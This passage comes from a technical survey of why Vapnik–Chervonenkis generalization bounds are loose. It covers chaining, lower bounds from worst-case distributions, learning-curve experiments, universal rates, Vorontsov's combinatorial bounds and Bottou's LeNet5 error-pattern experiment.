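The general VC term is roughly √(d · ln(2em/d) / m). The logarithm comes from a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all the labellings. Chaining, a technique Richard Dudley introduced in 1967, removes the logarithm. *A Chaining Algorithm for Online Nonparametric Regression* (2015) explains that a single union bound is crude because similar functions have strongly correlated fluctuations. If two classifiers disagree on 1% of inputs, the difference between their error rates on a sample has a standard deviation of at most 0.1/√m, while the standard deviation of one classifier's error rate can be as large as 0.5/√m.

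Chaining uses this by approaching each classifier in stages:

1. Choose a small set of representatives such that every classifier disagrees with one of them on at most a quarter of the sample.
2. Choose a larger set that brings the disagreement down to one sixteenth, then one sixty-fourth, and so on. At stage k the disagreement is at most 4^(−k).
3. Link each representative to a nearby one in the coarser set before it. Every classifier is then at the end of a chain of links.
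4. Apply the union bound separately to the links at each stage, and add up the results.

Later stages have more links, but each link contributes a smaller fluctuation. By a theorem of David Haussler, stage k needs at most e(d + 1)(2e · 4^k)^d representatives. The logarithm of this number grows roughly like kd and does not depend on m. *Stochastic Chaining and Strengthened Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2022) shows that stage k therefore contributes at most a constant times 2^(−k)√(kd/m). The sum of 2^(−k)√k over all stages is about 1.35, so the total is at most a constant times √(d/m), with no logarithm. No bound that holds for every distribution can have a better rate.

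Leboeuf and colleagues examine a chaining bound from a 2002 text by Gábor Lugosi. The bound has no logarithm, but its constant is large. For d = 50, its main term is about 51√(d/m). Vapnik's term is about 2.3√(d/m) with 2,000 examples, because the square root of ln(2em/d) is then 2.3. Lugosi's bound comes to 8.1 for the same 2,000 examples and does not fall below 1 until there are more than 100,000. At a million examples, Leboeuf and colleagues find it more than 30 times as large as their own bound, which still contains the logarithm.

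The chaining bound eventually becomes smaller than Vapnik's, because the logarithm in Vapnik's bound grows without limit. Leboeuf and colleagues set the two bounds equal to find the crossover. The logarithm has to reach about 776, which requires m to be on the order of 10^335 times d. This estimate is too low, because it leaves out a positive part of Lugosi's chaining bound and uses a version of Vapnik's bound √2 times as large as the one used here. With the full chaining term and the smaller version of Vapnik's bound, the crossover for d = 50 is beyond 10^1100 times d.

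Lugosi's constant is not unusually bad. Aistleitner (2015), in *Fully explicit large deviation inequalities for empirical processes*, wanted a chaining result with explicit constants for numerical integration. An influential earlier theorem by Michel Talagrand had left its constant unspecified, and Talagrand wrote that finding the best one would take "more energy than the author has left at this point".

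Aistleitner proved that 2,576 · d(1 + ε)/ε² points are enough to represent every event in a class of VC dimension d to within ε. The constant in his previous result was about 67 million. For d = 50 and ε = 0.05, the new formula gives 54 million points, while Vapnik's formula gives about 202,000 examples for a complexity term of 0.05.

*Bounding the expectation of the supremum of an empirical process* (2014) compares two bounds with the same trade-off. One has a constant of 2√2 but includes the logarithm of the sample size, while the other removes that logarithm but has a constant of 72.

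A chaining term of c√(d/m) is smaller than Vapnik's only if c² is less than ln(2em/d). For d = 50, c must be below 2.3 at 2,000 examples, 3.4 at a million and about 5 at a trillion. Aistleitner cites a better result for one special class, boxes with a corner at the origin, that corresponds to c = 10. With that constant, the chaining term would become smaller than Vapnik's only above about 5 × 10^42 examples per unit of VC dimension, so the bound would be looser at any practical sample size despite its better rate.

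A small amount of chaining can still help. Catoni uses a single stage, which leaves a term of the form ln(ln m) but keeps the constants small. For a million examples, d = 10 and a training error of 20%, his bound falls from 0.2075 to 0.2067, which reduces the complexity term by about a tenth.

### Recent attempts to improve the constants

No bound from 2025 or 2026 with the same generality appears to improve on the figure of 0.165. One attempt is that of Iosevich, Vagharshakyan and Wyman (2026), in *A Refinement of Vapnik–Chervonenkis' Theorem*. They replace Hoeffding's inequality with a normal approximation, whose tail is smaller, and add a term for the error of the approximation. Their limit on the probability of a gap larger than ε, in either direction, is

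τ(m) · ( e^(−2mε²) / (ε√(2πm)) + 0.4748/√m )

The added term makes this bound useless in practice, because it does not depend on ε and grows in proportion to the number of labellings. With 2,000 examples, the bound on the probability exceeds 1 once the class has 95 labellings, and even the class of thresholds on a line has 2,001. Iosevich and colleagues argue that the normal term dominates when ε√m is large, but the normal term shrinks exponentially as ε√m grows, while the added term does not.

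The proof also has a gap because it picks one set for each labelling after seeing the sample, then applies an inequality that holds only for sets chosen beforehand. The purpose of the ghost sample is to avoid this problem.

### How much better proofs can gain

In the example, careful constants and an exact tail reduce the bound by a factor of 2.2. If the measured gap were 0.05, the bound would fall from 7.4 times the gap to 3.3 times. The reduction matters for small classes. With d = 50 and no training errors, the bound of Leboeuf and colleagues drops below 1 at about 54 examples and below 0.5 at about 400. They recommend such bounds for decision trees, rule lists and other interpretable classifiers, whose VC dimension people can calculate or estimate.

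For large neural networks the gain is negligible. In the most uneven split, the classifier is wrong on all m' ghost examples and right on every training example. This split has probability 1/C(m + m', m). The exact-tail bound can be below 1 only if this probability times 4τ(m + m') is at most δ. But if d is at least m, the Sauer-Shelah sum for τ(m + m') includes C(m + m', m), so the product is at least 4 and the bound is 1 for every size of ghost sample.

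This is true of the MNIST network from the first section, so the most careful version of the proof lowers its bound from 1.18 to 1.

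## Looseness from guarding against the worst distribution

The VC bound holds for every probability distribution, so it must be at least as large as the gap under the worst one. That distribution puts all its probability on d shattered points and labels them almost at random.

### Coin-flip labels on shattered points

In one example, each of d points that the class shatters has probability 1/d. Labels are random: at some points the label is 1 with probability (1 + b)/2, and at the others with probability (1 − b)/2, where b is small and positive. The learner doesn't know which points are which. The best classifier predicts the likelier label at every point and has an error of (1 − b)/2. It belongs to the class, which can label the points in every possible way. Any other classifier's excess error, its true error minus that of the best one, is b times the fraction of points where it predicts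 the less likely label.

Now suppose that fair coin tosses decide which way each point leans. The labels at one point then carry no information about the others. The learner has only about m/d labels from which to judge each point, and it can do no better than a majority vote. Among k labels, the lead of the likelier one has mean bk and standard deviation of about √k. The vote therefore goes the wrong way with probability of about Φ(−b√k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and

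excess error ≈ b · Φ(−b√(m/d))

If b is much larger than √(d/m), the votes are almost always right. If b is much smaller, the votes are little better than guesses, but wrong guesses add almost nothing to the error. The excess error is largest, at about 0.17√(d/m), when b ≈ 0.75√(d/m). This is an average over all 2^d patterns of leaning, so for every learner at least one pattern gives an excess error at least that large.

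Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, proved that for every class of VC dimension d and every learner, some distribution forces an expected excess error of about 0.17√(d/m) when m, the number of training examples, is large relative to d. The exact limit of the constant as m/d grows is 0.16997. If the class consists of all labellings of d points, a learner that minimises training error does no worse than this bound. Earlier work had reached a constant of 0.125 by different methods.

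With d = 50 and m = 2,000, the worst coins land on their likelier side 56% of the time. The vote is wrong at 23% of the points, and the excess error is 0.027. The generalisation gap is larger, about 0.048, because the learned classifier also fits some of the noise. With fair coins, every classifier has the same expected error, so the excess error is zero, but the gap rises to 0.063, or 0.40√(d/m). The VC term of 0.370 is about six times that. Better constants and removing the logarithm could reduce this factor, but no bound that covers every distribution can shrink faster than √(d/m).

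If the VC dimension d of the MNIST network from the first section equals its 2.384 million parameters, the m = 55,000 training examples can include at most 2.3% of the shattered points. For m below d/2, Kontorovich and Pinelis give a lower limit of ½(1 − m/d) on the error that the worst distribution can force on any learner, which here is 0.488. The VC bound of 1.18 is only 2.4 times this limit, while the limit is 33 times the measured 0.015. By ratio, most of the slack reflects how much easier handwritten digits are to predict than coin flips. They are easier only for a suitable algorithm, since a learner that memorised the training images and guessed on all others would still be wrong on about half of the new digits.

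### Less noise and faster rates

The labels in most datasets are far less noisy than a coin that lands on one side 56% of the time. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, worked out how the worst case changes when the best classifier in the class has a given error L. Their distribution puts most of its probability on one point whose label is certain, and spreads the rest over d − 1 points with noisy labels. This forces an excess error of order √(Ld/m), which falls as L does. Once L is below about d/m, the excess error is of order d/m.

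The construction for L = 0 needs no noisy labels. Each of the d − 1 rare points has probability 1/m and a fixed but unknown label. A sample of m examples misses each rare point with probability about 1/e, and the learner then has to guess its label, so the expected error is at least about (d − 1)/(2em). In the running example this is 0.0045, or 0.009 if the learner guesses wrong every time. The best zero-error bound in the previous section, 0.165, is about 18 times the larger figure.

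An upper limit with the same dependence on L holds for finite classes. In 1996, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, derived it for learners that minimise training error over M classifiers:

excess error ≤ 2√(L·a) + a, where a = ln(M/δ)/m

The second term is larger than the first until the sample size m reaches ln(M/δ)/(4L), and smaller after that. If the best classifier has an error of 1%, the bound falls roughly as 1/m until m reaches 25 ln(M/δ), then roughly as 1/√m.

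Noise is also less harmful if it is never close to even. Suppose that at every input the likelier label leads by at least b, with b now fixed, and that the class contains the classifier that always predicts it. A classifier with excess error e then disagrees with the best one on at most a fraction e/b of inputs. The difference between their training errors has mean e and a standard deviation of at most √(e/(bm)). With roughly d independent ways to go wrong, chance can hide an excess error of about √d standard deviations. Setting e equal to √(ed/(bm)) gives

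e ≈ d/(bm)

up to logarithms. With b = 1 there is no noise and the rate is d/m. With b = √(d/m), as in the coin-flip distribution, the formula returns √(d/m). Statisticians call this assumption Massart's noise condition. Tsybakov's weaker version allows nearly even labels at some inputs, provided that such inputs are rare, and leads to rates between 1/√m and 1/m. Under Massart's condition, the part of the generalisation gap that depends on d shrinks at the faster rate too. What remains is the random fluctuation of a single classifier's training error, which has nothing to do with the richness of the class.

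### Cohn and Tesauro's experiments

Without noise, the worst-case error is of order d/m. In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* (1990), Cohn and Tesauro tested whether small networks learn faster than that on average. They measured learning curves, which plot error on new data against the number of training examples.

Two of their tasks had 50 inputs. In the majority task, the inputs are bits, and the correct output is 1 if more than half of them are 1. In the real-valued threshold task, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the output is 1 if their sum exceeds 25. A network without hidden units is a linear classifier and can compute either function. Its VC dimension is 51 in both cases.

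Cohn and Tesauro trained 20 networks for each training-set size from 40 to 500, in steps of 20. Each network started from random weights and trained on its own random examples until it classified all of them correctly by a set margin. They discarded runs that failed to do so within 50,000 passes through the data (3.8% for majority and 7.7% for the threshold). They tested the remaining networks on 2,048 new examples.

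They then fitted two curves to the average errors, one falling exponentially with m and one falling like 1/m. To judge each fit, they generated artificial datasets from the fitted curve, with as much noise as in the measurements, and compared the correlations. For majority, the exponential curve had an r² of 0.982, higher than in 40% of its artificial datasets, while the r² of the 1/m curve was higher than in only 6% of its own. For the real-valued threshold, the 1/m curve had an r² of 0.996, higher than in 40% of its artificial datasets, while the exponential curve had an r² of 0.943, higher than in 14%.

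Two harder tasks had 26 inputs. Twenty-five worked as before, and the last was a bit that reversed the correct answer when it was 1. These tasks require hidden units, and in practice the networks needed three to train reliably. Cohn and Tesauro ran 40 networks for each training set size from 40 to 1,000 examples. They fitted only the part of the curves beyond about 200 examples, where the shape changed. The real-valued version again followed 1/m (r² = 0.997, against 0.959 for the exponential). The binary version looked exponential (r² = 0.994, against 0.940 for 1/m), but Cohn and Tesauro treated that result with caution because the artificial data slightly favoured 1/m and part of the curve seemed to fall more slowly than an exponential.

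Cohn and Tesauro plotted two theoretical bounds, and all four curves lay below both. The real-valued curves stayed within a small constant factor of the lower of these bounds, by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, while the binary curves fell increasingly far below it. They concluded that worst-case bounds may be more relevant to typical performance than people had realised. But they warned that the bound by Haussler and his co-authors is for Bayes-optimal learners, and they did not know whether their training method was Bayes-optimal. The choice of bound matters a great deal. The zero-error form of the VC bound, which covers every classifier that fits the sample, gives an error bound of 0.83 for d = 51 and m = 500.

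### Why equal VC dimensions give different curves

Thresholds on a line show the same contrast in a form simple enough to calculate. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) compares thresholds on whole numbers with thresholds on real numbers, both of which have VC dimension 1.

Suppose that the input is a whole number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and that the correct label is 1 from 6 upwards. The learner puts its threshold at the smallest training example with label 1, or labels everything 0 if there is none. It makes no errors at all once it has seen a 6, and the probability that m examples contain no 6 is 0.9^m. Adding up the cases in which it has also missed 7, 8 and so on gives

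expected error = 0.1 · (0.9^m + 0.8^m + 0.7^m + 0.6^m + 0.5^m)

For larger m the first term dominates, and each additional example reduces the error by a tenth. If the input is instead a real number between 0 and 1 and the true threshold is one half, the nearest example above the threshold is always some distance from it. This distance averages about 1/(m + 1), and so does the error.

| Training examples m | Error, whole numbers | Error, real numbers |
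|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.013 | 0.048 |
| 40 | 0.0015 | 0.024 |
| 80 | 0.00002 | 0.012 |

Bousquet and colleagues give a general argument for finite classes without noise. If ε is the smallest positive error of any classifier in a class of M, the probability that some classifier with nonzero error fits all m examples is at most M(1 − ε)^m. The expected error therefore eventually falls exponentially in m.

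This argument is not enough to explain Cohn and Tesauro's majority curve. A linear classifier can differ from majority on just one of the 2^50 possible inputs, so ε is about 10^−15, and the exponential limit is useless until m is far beyond 10^15. Yet their curves were exponential with m below 500. Part of the reason may be that a network can compute majority without exact weights. With the cut-off at 25.5, it makes no errors if all its weights are within 1.9% of 1. In the real-valued task, a network with unequal weights misclassifies some inputs near the boundary.

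Physicists had predicted exponential learning curves for tasks with a gap between zero error and the next lowest possible error. Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, found no evidence of such a gap in the tasks with exponential curves. In their earlier paper, they had suggested that the training process might avoid near-perfect solutions.

### Counting classifiers by their error

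The 1996 analysis by Haussler and colleagues, which borrows its methods from statistical physics, predicts whole learning curves. The usual bound for a finite class without noise treats every classifier whose error is above ε as if its error were exactly ε. Each then survives m examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, and the bound multiplies this by the size of the class. But a classifier with an error of 40% is far less likely to survive than one with an error of 5%, and most classifiers in a typical class are bad. Haussler and colleagues therefore sort the classifiers into shells of equal error. If Q_j classifiers have error ε_j, the probability that any classifier with error ε_i or more survives is at most the sum of

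Q_j · (1 − ε_j)^m

over all shells from ε_i upwards. Whether a shell matters depends on a competition between the logarithm of Q_j, which they call entropy, and −m · ln(1 − ε_j), which they call energy. A crowded shell can keep the bound high until m is large enough to empty it, and then the bound may drop suddenly.

The main example is a linear classifier with N weights, each either +1 or −1, and inputs spread evenly in all directions. A classifier that differs from the correct one in j weights has an error of arccos(1 − 2j/N)/π, and the C(N,j) classifiers with this error form a shell. For large N, the bound that sums over shells falls slowly as the number of training examples m increases, then drops to zero at m = 1.448N. The usual bound, like the VC bound, requires about N^(3/2) examples to exclude every imperfect classifier. For N = 100 and δ = 0.05, the sum over shells guarantees perfect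 learning from about 160 examples, and the usual bound from about 1,100. Non-rigorous calculations from physics put the actual transition to perfect learning at 1.245N for a classifier chosen at random from those that fit the training data, and exhaustive computer searches up to N = 32 are consistent with this.

The function being learned can matter as much as the distribution of the inputs. In another of their examples, the classifiers are conjunctions, such as "inputs 2, 5 and 9 are all 1", over N random bits. If the correct label is always 1, each example eliminates about half of the remaining variables, so the learner needs only about log₂ N examples, or 10 for N = 1,000. The VC bound would require on the order of N examples. If the correct label is always 0, the error has no sudden drop and declines roughly like 1/m, where m is the number of examples.

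Noise slows the learning curves, and how fast a bound declines depends on how the analysis handles that noise. Haussler and colleagues added random disturbances to the inputs of the classifier with ±1 weights. A bound that uses only the size of the class and a worst-case view of the noise declines like α^(−1/2), where α = m/N. Sorting by shells improves this to (ln α)/α. If the analysis also uses how often a classifier of given error disagrees with the best one, the bound declines like ((ln α)/α)².

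The theory of Haussler and colleagues requires knowing the distribution of the inputs, and its main results cover only finite classes. They therefore call it descriptive, a way to understand learning curves but not yet a tool for applications.

### Rates for a distribution fixed in advance

The coin-flip distribution changes with the sample size, as Devroye and Lugosi point out for worst-case constructions of this kind. Its bias is 0.75√(d/m), so the coins become fairer as the learner collects more data. In practice the source of the data stays the same. If the bias in the example with d = 50 is fixed at its value for m = 2,000, the excess error falls from 0.027 to about 0.001 at 20,000 examples and 0.00001 at 50,000. The worst distributions for those two sample sizes give excess errors of 0.0085 and 0.0054.

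Bousquet and colleagues studied how expected error changes as m grows for a fixed distribution. A class has a universal rate R(m) if a single learner achieves an expected error of at most C·R(cm) for every distribution, where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution. They proved that, without noise, every class with at least three classifiers has one of three optimal rates: exponential, 1/m or arbitrarily slow.

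The rate depends on how long an opponent can keep a learner uncertain. The opponent presents points one at a time and chooses each label freely, as long as some classifier in the class agrees with all the labels so far. With thresholds on real numbers, the opponent can always present a point between the largest 0 and the smallest 1, so both labels stay available forever, whatever the earlier labels were. With thresholds on whole numbers, the first label of 1 leaves only finitely many thresholds, so the opponent eventually runs out of points that could take either label. The optimal rate is exponential if no strategy for presenting points keeps both labels available forever, whatever labels are chosen. A similar game with growing groups of points separates 1/m from arbitrarily slow rates.

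This classification has little to do with VC dimension. Bousquet and colleagues construct a class from separate sets of 1, 2, 3 and more points, where each classifier can label one set in any way and gives 0 everywhere else. Its VC dimension is infinite, so no worst-case guarantee exists, yet its universal rate is exponential. Conversely, Antos and Lugosi showed in 1998 that for some classes of finite VC dimension d, for every learner there is a fixed distribution under which its error is at least about d/(2m) for infinitely many m. For such classes, fixing the distribution improves on the worst-case rate by at most a constant factor.

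Later work extended the theory to noisy labels and to learners that minimise training error. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) settled the optimal rates with noise. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) classified the rates of training-error minimisation without noise, and *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) did the same with noise. In the table, o(1/√m) means a rate that eventually falls below any fixed multiple of 1/√m, and e^(−o(m)) means a rate slightly slower than exponential. With noise, the rates are for excess error.

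| Setting | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Worst distribution for each m, finite VC dimension | 1/m | 1/√m |
| Fixed distribution, best learner | e^(−m), 1/m or arbitrarily slow | e^(−m), e^(−o(m)), o(1/√m) or arbitrarily slow |
| Fixed distribution, minimising training error | e^(−m), 1/m, ln(m)/m or arbitrarily slow | e^(−m), o(1/√m) or arbitrarily slow |

With noise, only finite classes reach the fully exponential rate. A universal rate cannot replace the VC bound as a guarantee, because its constants C and c depend on the unknown distribution. Without knowing them, someone with 2,000 examples cannot use an exponential rate to calculate a bound on the error.

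## Looseness from counting classifiers that training never selects

The VC bound limits the probability that at least one classifier in the class has a large gap between training and test error. Training returns only one classifier, and the probability that this one has a large gap can be much lower. Even across many different training samples, an algorithm returns only some of the classifiers in the class, because most of them fit the data badly.

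The proof does not calculate even that first probability exactly. Similar labellings tend to have large gaps on the same samples, so the union bound counts almost the same event many times.

### Thresholds on six points

Both losses appear in a class small enough to count by hand. Suppose six points lie on a line and all have the correct label 0. A threshold classifier assigns 1 to the points at or above its threshold, so such classifiers can label the six points in seven ways. Classifier a0 has its threshold to the right of all the points and makes no mistakes, a1 gets the rightmost point wrong, a2 the two rightmost, and so on. In the table, 1 marks a mistake, and the points are numbered from the right.

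| Point | a0 | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 | a6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There are 20 ways to split the points into three for training and three for testing. A classifier fails on a split if it makes at least two more mistakes in the test half than in the training half. Classifier a2 fails on the four splits that put points 1 and 2 in the test half. Classifier a3 fails only on the split that puts points 1, 2 and 3 in the test half. Classifier a4 fails on the four splits whose test half comes entirely from points 1 to 4, and the others never fail.

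The union bound adds 4, 1 and 4 to get 9 splits out of 20, or 0.45. This sum counts two splits more than once, because all three classifiers fail when the test half is points 1, 2 and 3, and both a2 and a4 fail when it is points 1, 2 and 4. There are only six different splits on which at least one classifier fails, so the exact probability is 0.30.

On two of those six splits, a4 is the only classifier that fails. It makes one training mistake on each, while a0 makes none, so an algorithm that minimises training error does not return a4 on either split. Even if the algorithm breaks every tie by returning the classifier with the most test mistakes, it fails on only four splits, a probability of 0.20.

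The differences are much larger with more points. The next table repeats the calculation for 200 points, split into 100 for training and 100 for testing. The last column shows the largest gap that each method cannot rule out with 95% confidence.

| Calculation | Probability of a gap of 0.1 or more | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound over all 201 classifiers | 10.4 | 0.22 |
| Any classifier in the class, exact | 0.37 | 0.17 |
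| The classifier that training returns, exact | 0.0008 | 0.04 |

Ignoring the overlap multiplies the probability by 28, and including classifiers that training doesn't return multiplies it by about another 480. The effect on the limit for the gap is smaller, because these probabilities fall quickly as the gap grows. Of the 0.18 between the first and last limits, 0.05 comes from ignoring overlap and 0.13 from including classifiers that training doesn't return. The complexity term in the general form of the VC bound is 0.32 for this class and 100 training examples.

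### Vorontsov's combinatorial bounds

Vorontsov (2011), in *Recent Advances on Generalization Bounds*, builds a theory on counts of this kind. He assumes only that every split of a finite set of N examples into m for training and N − m for testing is equally likely. The theory involves no unknown distribution and therefore no true error. The probability of overfitting is the fraction of splits on which the returned classifier's test error exceeds its training error by at least ε.

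For one fixed classifier that makes K mistakes on the N examples, the fraction is exactly the hypergeometric tail Hyp(x, m, K, N), in the notation used earlier for the exact-tail bound. Here x = (m/N)(K − ε(N − m)) is the largest number of training mistakes compatible with a gap of ε. Vorontsov writes the VC bound as the sum of these tails over all classifiers with different patterns of mistakes, so the only looseness left comes from covering the whole class and adding up overlapping events.

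Vorontsov attributes these two losses to two properties of a class that the VC bound does not account for. The first is splitting, which means that the class divides into layers by number of mistakes, and only the lowest layers contain classifiers suited to the task. Haussler and colleagues' shells of equal error, described in the previous section, use the same property. The second is similarity, which he also calls connectivity, and it means that a typical classifier has neighbours that differ from it on a single example.

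To use both properties, he draws a graph that links two classifiers if one makes all the mistakes of the other and exactly one more. He also assumes a pessimistic learner, which minimises training mistakes and breaks ties by choosing the classifier with the most test mistakes. This learner can return a given classifier only if the split meets two conditions.

- Let u be the number of examples on which a neighbour one layer up makes its extra mistake. All u must be in the training sample. If one of them were in the test sample, that neighbour would tie on training mistakes and make more test mistakes, so the learner would prefer it.
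- Let w be the number of the classifier's mistakes that better classifiers, reached by going down the graph, avoid. All w must be in the test sample, since otherwise one of those classifiers would make fewer training mistakes.

The probability that a random split puts u given examples in the training sample and w others in the test sample is C(N − u − w, m − u)/C(N, m). Vorontsov's bound multiplies this by the tail for the remaining examples and adds up the results over all classifiers:

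probability of overfitting ≤ Σ [ C(N − u − w, m − u) / C(N, m) ] · Hyp(x, m − u, K − w, N − u − w)

If u and w are zero for every classifier, this reduces to the VC bound. Otherwise, a classifier's contribution falls exponentially as u and w increase. When the training and test halves are the same size, a classifier with w = 20 contributes less than one millionth, because all 20 of those mistakes would have to land in the test half.

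In the 200-point example, a classifier with K mistakes has u = 1 and w = K, and the bound gives exactly the 0.0008 in the table. Another of Vorontsov's bounds uses similarity alone and still covers every classifier in the class. For the same example it gives 3.5, which is about a third of the union bound's 10.4 but still above 1, so it places no limit on a probability.

The thresholds in these examples form what Vorontsov calls a monotone chain, in which each classifier makes one more mistake than the one before. His bound is exact for these chains and for their counterparts in several dimensions, where classifiers form a lattice and a step in any direction adds one mistake. An earlier paper, *Exact combinatorial bounds on the probability of overfitting for empirical risk minimization* (Vorontsov, 2010), gives exact results for six families, the smallest of which contains only two classifiers.

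Real classes are less regular, so Vorontsov compared the bounds with Monte Carlo estimates, made by drawing many random splits and counting the failures. The task had 100 points in the plane from two perfectly separable classes. The vertical axis runs to 3 in his plot of the bound that uses both splitting and similarity, and to 300 in the plot that adds the bound based on similarity alone. Since a probability can't exceed 1, neither bound is informative for the smallest gaps. The two scales suggest that accounting for splitting improved the bound by about two orders of magnitude on this task.

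The bound requires a table of each classifier's mistakes on all N examples, including those in the test sample. Someone who has only the training sample therefore cannot calculate it, but it can still explain why a gap was small.

### Noisy labels and rule learning

Exact calculation is also harder when the two classes overlap. *Combinatorial bounds of overfitting for threshold classifiers* (Ishkina, 2018) studies this case for thresholds on a line. Moving the threshold past a point sometimes adds a mistake and sometimes removes one, so the number of mistakes goes up and down along the chain. The paper gives an algorithm that calculates the exact probability of overfitting in time that grows at most like N^5, whereas enumerating the splits directly would take exponential time.

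Ishkina checked the bounds against the exact answer, using 240 examples, 160 of them for training, and a gap of 0.05. Every classifier in the family made the same 20 mistakes, and she varied how many more the best one made. Vorontsov's bound was exact only when the best classifier made no other mistakes, so a threshold separated the remaining examples perfectly. As the best classifier got worse, that bound became too high, and so did a later refinement of it. The VC bound was too high throughout. Ishkina concludes that the known bounds are too inflated for practical use even for one-dimensional thresholds. Citing Vorontsov's 2008 work, she describes the classical bounds as too large by orders of magnitude.

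An inflated bound can still improve a learning algorithm. *Tight Combinatorial Generalization Bounds for Threshold Conjunction Rules* (Vorontsov and Ivahnenko, 2011) applied the method to rules that combine a few thresholds, such as "measurement 1 is at most a and measurement 2 is at most b". Standard algorithms score a candidate rule by how many training examples of the right and wrong class it picks out, without accounting for the overfitting that comes from tuning the thresholds. Vorontsov and Ivahnenko used the bound to correct both counts before computing the score. They did not have to go through every rule, because the lowest 5 to 10 layers of the graph contributed nearly all of the total.

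The correction was tested on six small datasets, mostly medical, with 40 to 690 examples each. When the rules voted with weights, the correction reduced test error on every dataset, by 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points. When the algorithm applied the rules in a fixed order, the reduction was 0.7 to 3.5 points.

### Bottou's experiment with a neural network

Nobody can list all the classifiers in a neural network's class, so Bottou (see the section on proofs) counted the ones that training produces. He randomly split 1,000 MNIST digits into 500 for training and 500 for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times. On each split he trained LeNet5 from the same initial weights. LeNet5 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and has 60,000 adjustable parameters. The median training error was 0.075 and the median test error was 0.14.

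Each trained network has an error pattern, a string of 1,000 zeros and ones that marks which digits it gets wrong. The pattern determines the training error and test error on any split, so networks with the same pattern count as one. Bottou repeats the VC argument with W, the number of patterns that the algorithm can produce over all possible splits, in place of the number that the whole class can produce. Setting the probability of failure to one half gives an approximate bound on the median gap:

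gap ≤ 2√( ν(1 − ν) · ln(4W) / 500 )

Here ν is the error rate on all 1,000 digits.

The VC dimension of this network is clearly larger than the number of examples, so the class can produce all 2^1000 patterns, or about 10^301. The resulting bound on the median test error is 1.25, which is vacuous. W would have to be 62 for the bound to match the measured gap.

The bound is not very sensitive to W, because W appears only inside a logarithm and a square root. Setting W to 10^8 gives a median test error of about 0.22, and setting it to 10^20 gives about 0.32. At 10^8, the bound on the gap relative to √(ν(1 − ν)) is 0.40, while the measured value is 0.21.

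Bottou tried to find the real W by training on more splits and counting the distinct patterns. He stopped after 18,000 splits because he lacked the computing power for more, and all 18,000 patterns were different. If there were only 10^8 equally likely patterns, the 162 million pairs of runs would have included at least one match with a probability of about 80% (the birthday problem). So W is probably above 10^8, but the experiment gives no upper limit. The only obvious one is the number of possible splits, about 10^299, which is almost as loose as the count for the whole class.

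Counting only what the algorithm returns therefore makes a useful bound possible, but Bottou could not show that W was small enough to give one. He reasons that the count should fall because the training method, which moves the weights in small steps, tends to stop at solutions close to where it started. Fixing the initial weights probably also helped, since other starting points would have added other patterns.

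### How much the error patterns overlap

The real number of patterns cannot be 62, because Bottou observed 18,000. The difference must come from other steps in the argument, and his measurements suggest the union bound. If different patterns failed independently and rarely, adding up their failure probabilities would be almost exact. With W patterns that each fail with probability η, the sum Wη would exceed the probability that at least one fails by only about (Wη)²/2.

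Bottou tested for independence by measuring the Hamming distance between patterns, which is the number of digits that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. For pairs of training runs, the distance was almost always close to 75. When he shuffled each pattern, keeping the number of mistakes but moving them to random digits, the distance was typically about 180.

Each network gets roughly 100 of the 1,000 digits wrong. Two networks at a distance of 75 share about 60 of these mistakes, while shuffled patterns share about 10. A split that puts many of the shared mistakes in the test half produces a large gap for thousands of patterns at once, and the union bound counts that split once for each pattern.

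The distances looked like those between random patterns on a much smaller set of digits. Bottou therefore checked how often the result for each digit changed from run to run. Only a minority changed. The rest were always classified correctly or always misclassified, whichever half they were in. He relates this to sample compression bounds, which depend on how many training examples are needed to determine the classifier.

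To reduce the double counting, he grouped similar patterns into balls. A ball of radius c contains all patterns within Hamming distance c of its centre. The gap of any pattern in a ball can exceed the centre's gap by at most c/500, so the union bound can sum over balls instead of individual patterns. With larger balls, there are fewer to count, but the bound must allow for larger differences within each one.

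After 10,000 training runs, a single ball of radius 120 covered every pattern. The allowance at that radius was 0.24, and the bound on the median test error was about 0.36. At radius 50, the allowance was 0.10 and covering the patterns took 3,317 balls. This gave a bound of about 0.28, twice the measured 0.14. For smaller radii, Bottou could not be confident that patterns from further runs would fall inside the balls he had already found.

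The method applies a single stage of the chaining described earlier to measured patterns. Bottou expects full chaining to do better because the patterns are so close together. He also acknowledges that the method makes little sense for measuring performance, since computing the test error takes a fraction of the time.

### Catoni's and Vovk's comments

*Comment: Transductive PAC-Bayes Bounds Seen as a Generalization of Vapnik–Chervonenkis Bounds* (Catoni, 2015), a reply published in the same book as Bottou's chapter, reaches similar conclusions using PAC-Bayes bounds. These bounds replace the count of classifiers with a measure of how far training moves a probability distribution over them. Transductive bounds concern the error on a particular second set of examples, as in Bottou's splits. In his rejoinder, Bottou welcomed the comparison and found it instructive that purely combinatorial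 and purely probabilistic arguments could describe the same phenomena.

Vovk (2015) praised Bottou's account of the sources of looseness but raised two objections, which Bottou accepted. One is about how much a bound depends on the data, for which Vovk distinguishes four levels. With each level, a bound can become more accurate but less useful for prediction, because it relies on quantities that nobody has observed when the prediction is needed. Bottou's bounds are at the last level, "data super-dependence", because the error patterns include mistakes on the test half.

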